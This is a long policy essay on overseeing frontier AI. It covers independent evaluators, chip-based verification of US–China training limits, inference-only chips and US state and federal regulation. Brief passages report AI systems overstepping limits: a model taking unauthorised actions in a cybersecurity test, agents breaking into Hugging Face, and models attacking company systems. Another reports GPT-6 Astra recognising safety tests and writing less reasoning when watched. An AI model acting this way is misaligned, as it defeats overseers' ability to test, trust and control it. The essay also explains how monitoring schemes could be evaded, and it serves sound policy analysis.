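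Reviewing documents is easier to arrange but gives weaker evidence. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and METR assessed that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had the unredacted draft, but had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith. It warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. METR has since obtained much better evidence at Anthropic. In November it estimated how much faster the company was improving its models, which it could not have done by testing a finished model.

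Anthropic says two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, have been able to test its systems on an ongoing basis. AISI has no legal power to demand access, so it depends on companies' consent. A company that takes a test result seriously may still act on it voluntarily. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of AISI's 2026 cybersecurity tests, which helped prompt Anthropic to pause training unreleased models, though AISI couldn't have ordered it to.

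### Access and security

Anyone who can read a model's weights or training methods can leak them. CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. That worry is reasonable even if everyone at METR is honest, because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a single break-in could expose secrets from both. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes neither exposed sensitive information.

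Letting evaluators work inside a company probably adds little risk of leaks. If 1,000 employees can already see sensitive methods, adding six equally trustworthy evaluators increases the number of possible leakers by 0.6 percent. Companies can reduce the risk further by keeping the material on their own premises, as OpenAI did when it gave METR and Redwood devices that never left the building. Few alignment tests require evaluators to take away a copy of the weights.

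Other restrictions weaken the evidence. Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture, which rivals would value greatly. But a new architecture could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and an evaluator who can't see it must take the company's word that it doesn't. The public sees even less. The investigators' private report included more than 100 raw extracts from the agents' reasoning, but in August OpenAI let them publish only 30, and they had to paraphrase others.

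Mowshowitz accepts that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect, which makes full access expensive and annoying. But the same confidentiality rule can hide a trade secret or an embarrassing failure, and an outsider can't tell which. Courts handle similar disputes by letting a judge read the contested document in private. A regulator could check redactions the same way if the law gave it the right to see the original. Without that right, it would have to trust the company about both the danger and the need for secrecy.

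### Evaluators who need the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR nearly meets the financial part of this standard. It took no payment for its August investigation beyond the computing credits, and it has raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it still depends on companies for access, as its August investigators acknowledged.

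Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture, which agreed in 2025 to a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to business customers. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work. Both relationships give the evaluator something to lose, though that doesn't prove it will soften its findings.

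Jobs create a similar problem, because evaluators and AI companies recruit from the same small group of researchers. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI may hesitate to embarrass it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods. Similarly, American law bars many senior bank examiners from taking paid work at a bank they supervised until a year after they leave their job.

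The best evidence on how to reduce such dependence comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues report an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

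AI regulators could copy the central fund fairly easily, for instance by charging every frontier developer a compulsory fee. Repeat measurements would be harder, because alignment, unlike pollution, has no physical quantity to measure. Randomly assigning evaluators would also achieve little at first, since only a few organisations have the necessary skills. A legal right of access would help sooner, because an evaluator could then publish an unwelcome finding without the risk of not being invited back.

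## Verifying limits between rival states

A government can inspect companies on its own territory, but it has no such power in a rival country. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of frontier models, each would want proof that the other was complying, because a state that cheated could gain a lead over one that complied. Researchers have worked out in some detail how the two could check each other's use of computing power, but engineers have yet to build or test many of the tools needed.

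### What a training run reveals from outside

Koonin doubts that states can verify limits on AI development, because he considers it harder to detect than nuclear or biological weapons. A country that wants a bomb needs enrichment plants or reactors, which satellites can photograph, and uranium or plutonium, which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure. Even so, Iraq, Libya and North Korea each evaded the agency for a time. Biological weapons leave fewer traces, but companies that make DNA to order can check their orders for dangerous sequences. AI training, he argues, has no seismic or atmospheric signature, anyone can buy or rent the chips, and people can do the work even in a bedroom.

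How far this is true depends on the size of the training run. The table shows how many chips like Nvidia's H100 a developer would need to finish a run in 120 days, assuming each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small research model | 10^22 | 2–3 | 3 kW |
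| Smallest run that MIRI's draft treaty would ban | 10^24 | 240 | 0.3 MW |
| 70-billion-parameter model, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1,500 | 2 MW |
| Current frontier model | 10^27 | 240,000 | 340 MW |

The chips in the first row could fit in a bedroom, but the run in the last row draws as much electricity as roughly 280,000 American homes. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at a single site in Texas.

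The chips also depend on very few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on one German company, Zeiss, for their mirrors. According to Fithian, China has come closest to building the whole supply chain at home, but it can make only the second-best type of lithography machine and still imports other components. So frontier training has physical chokepoints, much like the ones Koonin credits with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons.

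His argument holds up better for smaller runs. His example, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on a rented cluster, needs about 1,500 chips according to the table, and a large data centre could hide that many among its ordinary work. He is also right that outside observation can't reveal what a data centre is computing. A satellite might detect a site that draws 340 megawatts, but the chips inside could be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. A limit on training also doesn't restrict the use of a finished model that someone has stolen.

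### Checking training through the chips

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed verifying compliance with rules on AI training by monitoring the chips used for it. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) His scheme, with additions from later researchers, has five steps.

1. Register the chips. Manufacturers and large buyers report each chip's serial number and owner. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a first registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. An agreement with China would also need reports from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.
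2. Locate them. Inspectors count the chips in each data centre. Between visits, a server at a known place can send a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds is at most 400 km away.
3. Record what they run. From time to time, each chip's built-in software stores a hash of the model weights in its memory. A hash is a short string calculated from a larger file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can work out the file from it.
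4. Sample the records. Inspectors choose chips at random and read the stored hashes.
5. Compare them with the declared training. The developer hands over its data, its code and saved versions of the model. Inspectors check that the saved versions match the hashes, then repeat a few short stretches of training to see whether the declared data really turn one version into the next.

A developer that trained a forbidden model but declared a harmless one would have to invent a training history that produced the same hashes, which should be very difficult. However, chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so repeating a stretch of training rarely gives exactly the same weights. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences without letting a cheater hide anything in them.

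The scheme also fails if the owner can alter the software that stores the hashes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the hardware, which record network traffic or sense physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, for instance through programmes that protect whistleblowers. A state that defeated the chips' security would still have to fool the separate devices and keep its engineers quiet. Baker and colleagues caution that many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to break them.

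AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more confident about methods that already exist. It proposes that inspectors work alongside employees in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware by hand. It argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That seems right for a frontier run, which occupies many engineers for months, but a team of ten could probably keep a run of 10^24 FLOP secret.

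### What random checks can find

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the registered chips is doing forbidden work, the probability that n random checks find at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 1 percent and n = 300, P is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. P is almost the same whether a country has 100,000 chips or ten million. A forbidden frontier run would be even easier to find. If it used 100,000 of a country's million chips, 29 checks would give a 95 percent chance of finding it. Finding a run on 240 of the million chips with the same probability would take about 12,500 checks.

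The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise forbidden work when they check a chip that is running it. If they recognise it only half the time, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors may also raise false alarms. If one lawful chip in 1,000 looks suspicious, 300 checks of a fully compliant country have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one accusation, and between rivals even one accusation could endanger the agreement.

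Most importantly, every chip has to be on the list. If a state does all its forbidden work on unregistered chips, checks on registered ones will find nothing. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, worked with Fithian on a plan for a pause. He writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that their analysis suggests governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. Fithian explains that AI chips are expensive goods with long paper trails, since an American business that failed to declare them would lose large tax deductions. Tax records are weaker evidence when a government is hiding chips from a foreign rival, because it also controls the tax office.

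Hiding even 0.1 percent of the world's AI chips could eventually matter. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-class chips and one state hides 20,000 of them. Those chips would need about four years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run started two years later on the same chips could produce an equally capable model in a little over five months.

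### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty would combine most of these methods. The United States and China would run it through an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. Each could also gather its own evidence about the other, so neither would have to trust a neutral agency.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires. The ban would have covered several models well behind today's frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Existing models could remain in service.

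To enforce these limits, states would gather their chips into monitored facilities. Outside them, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in any one place, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed in the table, 16 chips take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is why Scher and colleagues can leave them unsupervised. But they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, so a small group could easily carry out a run that officially needs approval. A cheater could also keep 16 chips at each of 15 addresses, within the limit, and try to link all 240 over the internet.

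Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips by tracking the chip supply chain and electricity use, and by demanding inspections of suspicious sites. At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the monitored chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later replace some of these inspections, since finer controls would allow more uses of the chips with fewer visits.

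The most intrusive part of the draft treaty would restrict research on better algorithms and research that makes violations harder to detect. States would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Koonin's objection applies almost fully here, because a few people with a modest number of chips may develop a better algorithm, and there would be no equipment shipments to reveal their work. If a state broke the rules, the others could respond with sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and could disrupt a dangerous project if necessary.

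Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They accept that the political will for it doesn't exist.

### Chips that run models but can't train them

Fithian, Krueger, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than twenty other researchers proposed a different approach in October 2026. They would build the limit into the chips, which they call a "hardwired" pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make inference-only chips instead. (Inference means running a finished model.)

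The design relies on differences between training and inference. In each step of training, the chips calculate the model's predictions, work out how much each weight contributed to the errors, and change the weights. As Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin. Inference needs only the predictions, so a designer can leave out the circuits that change weights, or the very fast links that let thousands of chips work as one system.

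A designer can also reduce the amount of arithmetic a chip can do. Yuan and Long (2026) point out in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that generating text needs little calculation but a lot of memory, and that ordinary chips use less than a tenth of their arithmetic capacity for it. A chip with a tenth of the arithmetic capacity and more memory might generate text as well as today's chips do, but would take far longer to train a model.

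The strictest version of the design builds a single approved model into the circuits, so the owner can't replace the weights. The company Taalas already makes such chips. According to AI Central, Taalas changes only two of about 100 metal layers to switch models, and claims it can begin shipping cards about two months after receiving the new weights. At present, these chips soon go out of date. Fithian and Holliday, writing with the economist Barry Eichengreen in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, expect them to become more attractive if no new frontier models appear.

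Other specialists expect more difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years. It warns that owners could probably convert some of today's inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, to training without much effort. New chips would have to be deliberately designed to be bad at training, and a well-funded state would try hard to get around the restriction.

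Reinforcement learning is a particular problem because much of it is inference. The model attempts a task thousands of times, and the developer then uses the scores to change the weights. A cheater could run the attempts on inference-only chips and the updates on a smaller number of hidden training chips. If the inference-only chips accepted only approved weights, the attempts would have to come from an old model, which would make this method slower and less effective but might not stop it.

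A pause on training would also leave developers free to improve existing models in other ways, such as having them reason at length, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes as an alternative to larger pretraining runs. Inference-only chips suit long reasoning, so a pause enforced through such chips could make this progress cheaper.

### Ten years, and the chips that already exist

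The researchers suggest a pause of about ten years and assume that the United States and China both want one, provided each can confirm that the other has stopped. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining. The plan also allows internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips openly for declared projects. Alignment research would probably need these preserves, because comparing training methods requires training models.

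How long a pause can last depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient, as Fithian and his co-authors acknowledge. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take only 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP after ten years, which four H100-class chips could perform in four months. No inspection regime could find four chips. Progress would surely slow without frontier experiments to learn from, and if efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, training the same model in four months would still take about 4,200 chips after ten years. The ten-year figure is therefore plausible only if the pause also slows research on training methods. MIRI's draft tries to slow that research by law, while this plan mostly relies on the lack of hardware.

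Until factories can supply enough inference-only chips, the world would keep using its existing chips. States would register these, check that nobody trains frontier models on them and phase them out as replacements arrive. Fithian says the tools for checking are still under development. He expects the scale of frontier training to make up for their weaknesses, and notes that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

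*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* offers a cruder method for existing chips. The cables between server racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second. Governments could require slower cables that carry 100 megabytes a second, or attach devices to confirm that no more than 100 kilobytes a second pass through. If racks training a model with a trillion weights must exchange two terabytes after every step, each exchange takes five seconds over today's cables, more than five hours at 100 megabytes a second, and 231 days at 100 kilobytes a second.

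In 2023 researchers at DeepMind described a training method called DiLoCo that could weaken the middle option. It has groups of chips exchange their results about 500 times less often. If it worked at this scale, the five-hour exchange would add only about 40 seconds to each step, and communication would take 46 days over a run of 100,000 steps. At 100 kilobytes a second, it would take 127 years. Text needs little bandwidth, so the strictest limit wouldn't prevent the use of a rack to answer ordinary questions. It would hinder services that produce video and any model too large for one rack.

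States also need to know how much warning inspections would give them. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, borrows its term from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would have needed to make enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year, so that other states could react. A state that expelled inspectors and seized a million H100-class chips could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month, but it would need nearly ten months if only 100,000 training-capable chips were left. Replacing old training-capable chips would therefore give other states more time to react, even if inspectors can already see every chip. The essay adds that existing models help build their successors, so a pause that begins when models are more capable leaves less time to react.

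### Inspections and state secrets

Inspection has often failed for political reasons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. Where no arrangement does both, states continue to arm even though an agreement would save them money. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq's fears about inspection had some basis, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had placed agents in the United Nations inspection teams there.

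An inspector checking how much training a data centre does might also learn how to copy a model's weights, which new methods its developer uses, which military agencies rent the chips, or where a saboteur could do the most damage. Even registering chips could embarrass China, because an honest list would include any that Chinese companies obtained in breach of American export controls. The two governments might need an amnesty for those chips before they could begin counting. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan.

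Engineers can reduce this conflict in several ways. A developer can use a hash to commit to a set of weights without revealing them. Devices on network cables can report the volume of traffic but not its content. For the fifth step of Shavit's scheme, the two states could jointly build a small computing cluster that repeats the calculation from the sampled training records and outputs only "consistent" or "not consistent". In the 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on similar instruments for nuclear inspections, which would measure a warhead behind a barrier and show inspectors only a green or red light.

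Both sides must trust the monitoring device. The host worries that it secretly transmits information, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to report compliance. A common remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector pick one at random for use and another to take apart. This works well for simple electronics, but AI chips contain tens of billions of transistors and run complicated software, so even a careful inspection could miss a flaw that the other side had hidden. Simpler devices, such as meters that measure only network traffic or electricity use, are easier to trust but reveal less.

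The states could develop such equipment together, though *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that technical cooperation between rivals carries risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that if direct technical exchange seems too dangerous, the United States and China can begin by discussing their general approaches to testing. It adds that neither country should assume it has nothing to learn from the other. Chinese researchers have been inventive with far less computing power, and Chinese regulators have four years of experience with detailed AI rules.

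### The US–China dialogue

Official talks between the US and China are still far from verifying limits on AI. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on AI. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

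The two leaders planned to discuss this further in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before leaving for China that the talks should prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. None of the aims he listed involves inspections or limits on training.

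Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A US-China channel for incidents would still be useful. If American agents broke into a Chinese network the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would have to judge quickly whether it was facing an attack or an accident. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu says the channel's value will depend on how the text defines an incident and who answers at each end.

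Chinese experts have given little sign that Beijing wants a pause. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected American companies' calls to slow down. "Development is paramount," he said, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026). He thinks restrictions should aim to make AI trustworthy. One adviser doesn't decide China's policy, and the companies he was responding to are ahead. But the hardwired pause needs both governments to want to stop, and neither has said that it does.

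According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei has ranked possible agreements by difficulty. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. Koonin also favours narrow agreements, partly because he thinks states can verify them more easily.

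Narrow bans are not always easier to verify, though the political ranking makes sense. A biology model can run on a handful of chips, so inspectors could learn almost nothing from chip records about who uses one to design a pathogen. The chokepoint in Koonin's example is the companies that make DNA. Testing standards are easier to check in one respect, since a hash can prove that the model a company released is the one that evaluators tested. A speed limit is hard to verify even with complete records, because a model doing AI research uses the same chips in the same way as a model writing software for customers.

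### What chip records can't show

Compute verification shows how much computation a state has run and, at best, what kind of work it was, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the resulting model is aligned. A state could keep every training run below 10^24 FLOP, with accurate records to prove it, and still produce an agent that breaks into other people's servers.

MIRI's proposed halt would last until someone solves alignment, so Washington and Beijing would eventually have to agree that someone had. Inference-only chips would also require someone to approve the models they run. A mistaken approval could be expensive to correct, because an owner can't retrain a model whose weights are part of the circuits. Both plans also leave existing frontier models in service, with whatever faults they have.

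States could test each other's models, but a tester needs long access to the model and preferably to its internal workings, which are among a developer's most closely guarded secrets. Even friendly testers have trouble reaching a conclusion. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. Chinese inspectors would have the same difficulties with an American model, and would also suspect that its developer had prepared it for their visit.

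Koonin recommends public funding for interpretability research, which tries to work out from a network's internals what it has learned and how it will behave in new situations. He thinks progress would make oversight easier. The two governments could fund some of this work without a treaty, and publishing a method for inspecting models would reveal much less than letting a rival inspect one.

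## Who sets the rules for developers

Most people with a good understanding of frontier models work for the companies that build them. A government that asks for their help lets the companies shape the rules they will have to follow. If it relies on its own officials instead, they may demand evidence that no one can produce, or overlook the practices that matter most. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns of "a dangerous dynamic" when legislators depend on industry experts.

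Independent experts are scarce. The law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites data showing that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs work in government.

Aviation regulators have long had the same problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check designs on its behalf, partly because they know the aircraft best. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes modeling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA.

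Even people who fully understand the technology can write bad rules. Amodei writes that with a fixed list of safety requirements, like those in Anthropic's own scaling policy, items that matter very little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing. Laws are harder to rewrite than company policies, which can be changed in weeks. This is a good reason to make rules easy to revise, although flexible rules also suit the companies they regulate.

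### What Guha and colleagues found

Guha and colleagues argue that regulation has an alignment problem of its own. A law may miss its purpose, as in LawAI's examples of misspecified rules, or advance one value at the expense of another. For example, an auditor needs data on applicants' race to check whether hiring software treats racial groups equally, but a privacy rule may discourage the company from collecting it. Guha and colleagues examine whether companies could comply with each of four regulatory tools and whether an agency could enforce it.

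Officials need the least expertise to write disclosure rules, because they can ask for all "relevant" information without understanding how a model works. But a law can require information that doesn't exist, such as a reliable explanation of why a model gave a particular answer, and an agency needs skilled staff to check what companies submit. Even the federal government had trouble describing its own AI. A 2020 executive order told agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, and at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its face scanning as AI.

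Registration tells an agency which systems exist, so it can match later incident reports to the right system. Guha and colleagues worried about the number of models, since Hugging Face alone hosted more than 120,000. They also doubted that officials would punish companies that failed to register. Almost 55 percent of the clinical trials in one sample had broken federal reporting rules, yet officials avoided imposing the available fines.

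A licensing agency needs a standard for approving models. Car safety officials can design crash tests around common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. Developers also update their models often, so the agency must decide which updates need a new licence. By August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, but it was still working out how much such a device could change after approval.

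Auditing lacks agreed standards and independent auditors. In one study, health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to cite a major violation, even though they had a written code to apply. The hiring software company HireVue advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit, but let people read the audit only if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

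The article's main objection to licensing is that it may entrench large firms. Much of the work of applying is the same whatever a company's size, so it burdens small companies more. Guha and colleagues point to the drug industry, where competition is limited and one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.1 billion. That figure includes research, so it overstates the effect of licensing. They also cite evidence that states are more likely to require licences in health care where physicians' groups lobby more, which suggests that established professionals sometimes want barriers against newcomers.

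Licensing could also keep out the independent researchers who study open models and find their flaws. Without their help, a government would depend even more on the licensed companies for its knowledge of AI.

### Which findings have held up

Legislators have mostly chosen the policies Guha and colleagues preferred. Their article recommended incident reporting, along with third-party audits under government oversight. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws based on disclosure and incident reporting, and none requires developers to get a licence before training a model. Colorado had more demanding rules in its 2024 AI Act but replaced the act in May with a law based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC says the new law removes many important safety and testing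 requirements.

Registrations of frontier models have not overwhelmed agencies, despite fears that they would. The new laws cover only a few companies because they set high compute thresholds, in some cases combined with revenue thresholds. These thresholds also spare small firms most of the burden that Guha and colleagues expected.

Their doubts about catastrophic risk have held up less well. In 2024 they showed that Wikipedia gave much the same pointers as a chatbot on how to start a pandemic. A year later Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards against biological weapons. Models have since attacked real companies' systems during tests. The article's advice to tighten controls on laboratories and DNA suppliers is still sound, but those controls would not have stopped the July attack.

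They also advised against a new agency responsible for all AI, because at least eight federal agencies already had relevant powers. The EU has taken a more centralised approach to general-purpose models by putting the European Commission in charge of supervising them.

### What each authority can compel

The table compares the main rule-setters.

| Rule-setter | What it can require | Main limit |
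|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Documents, access to a model for evaluation, measures to reduce risk, withdrawal from the EU market | Most duties concern models that a company puts on the market |
| California, under SB 53 | A published safety framework, incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | No power to approve or block a model |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | A published safety plan, incident reports and registration | Full effect only from January 1, 2027 |
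| US president, by executive order | Action by federal agencies | Cannot create new duties for companies without support in a statute |
| White House Accord | Nothing | Voluntary |

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which partly makes up for its lack of staff. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

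California, however, regulates more of what companies do internally. Large frontier developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They usually have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it threatens lives. New York will allow 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois passed SB 315, which Anthropic supported and Amodei describes as transparency legislation.

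The US government has so far avoided imposing binding duties on AI developers. Amodei welcomed the Trump administration's executive order as an incremental step towards a greater role for government. On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These could become useful safeguards, but a company that ignored them would break no law. A company that misled customers or investors about them might still face action under ordinary consumer or securities law.

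### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws with a federal one, which is called pre-emption. Technology companies have asked for this to get a single set of rules, but Congress has yet to agree. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

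The White House then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that existing federal rules override conflicting state laws. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to do this.

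Federal pressure can stop a state bill without a court ruling. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee passed it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with almost 70 percent of the vote.

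In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). States could still have regulated many uses of AI, such as hiring. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states objected because they expected companies to use the preemption clause against other state measures too.

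Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. California and New York regulate two of these areas. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that changes the restriction on states to a "floor", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. By the end of November she had not released the full text.

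The elections of November 3 improved the prospects for a floor. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate. To override a veto, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

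Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes a December 1 debate that set out the main positions. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, said that conflicting state rules hurt smaller businesses most. Some laws, for instance, require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

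Fiefia's objection is strong if the federal law contains little. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold during a three-year freeze. A federal floor avoids this problem but gives up much of the uniformity companies want. Someone must then decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one, which is hard when one requires more audits and the other requires faster incident reports.

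Schruers's case for uniform rules is stronger for products than for frontier safety. A shop or hospital that uses AI in 50 states may struggle with 50 definitions, but a few very large developers can report the same incident to several states fairly cheaply. CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

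### Private regulators

Governments could also license private organisations to regulate AI developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident.
2. Private organisations apply for licences to act as regulators and show how their methods would achieve those outcomes.
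3. AI companies must buy supervision from one of the licensed regulators and follow its rules.
4. The regulators compete for clients by developing cheaper and more effective methods.
5. The government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Using private regulators eases the shortage of expertise, because they can pay salaries that a ministry can't, and officials need to judge only the results. Amodei's June proposal would let either a government agency or a set of authorised private organisations test frontier models.

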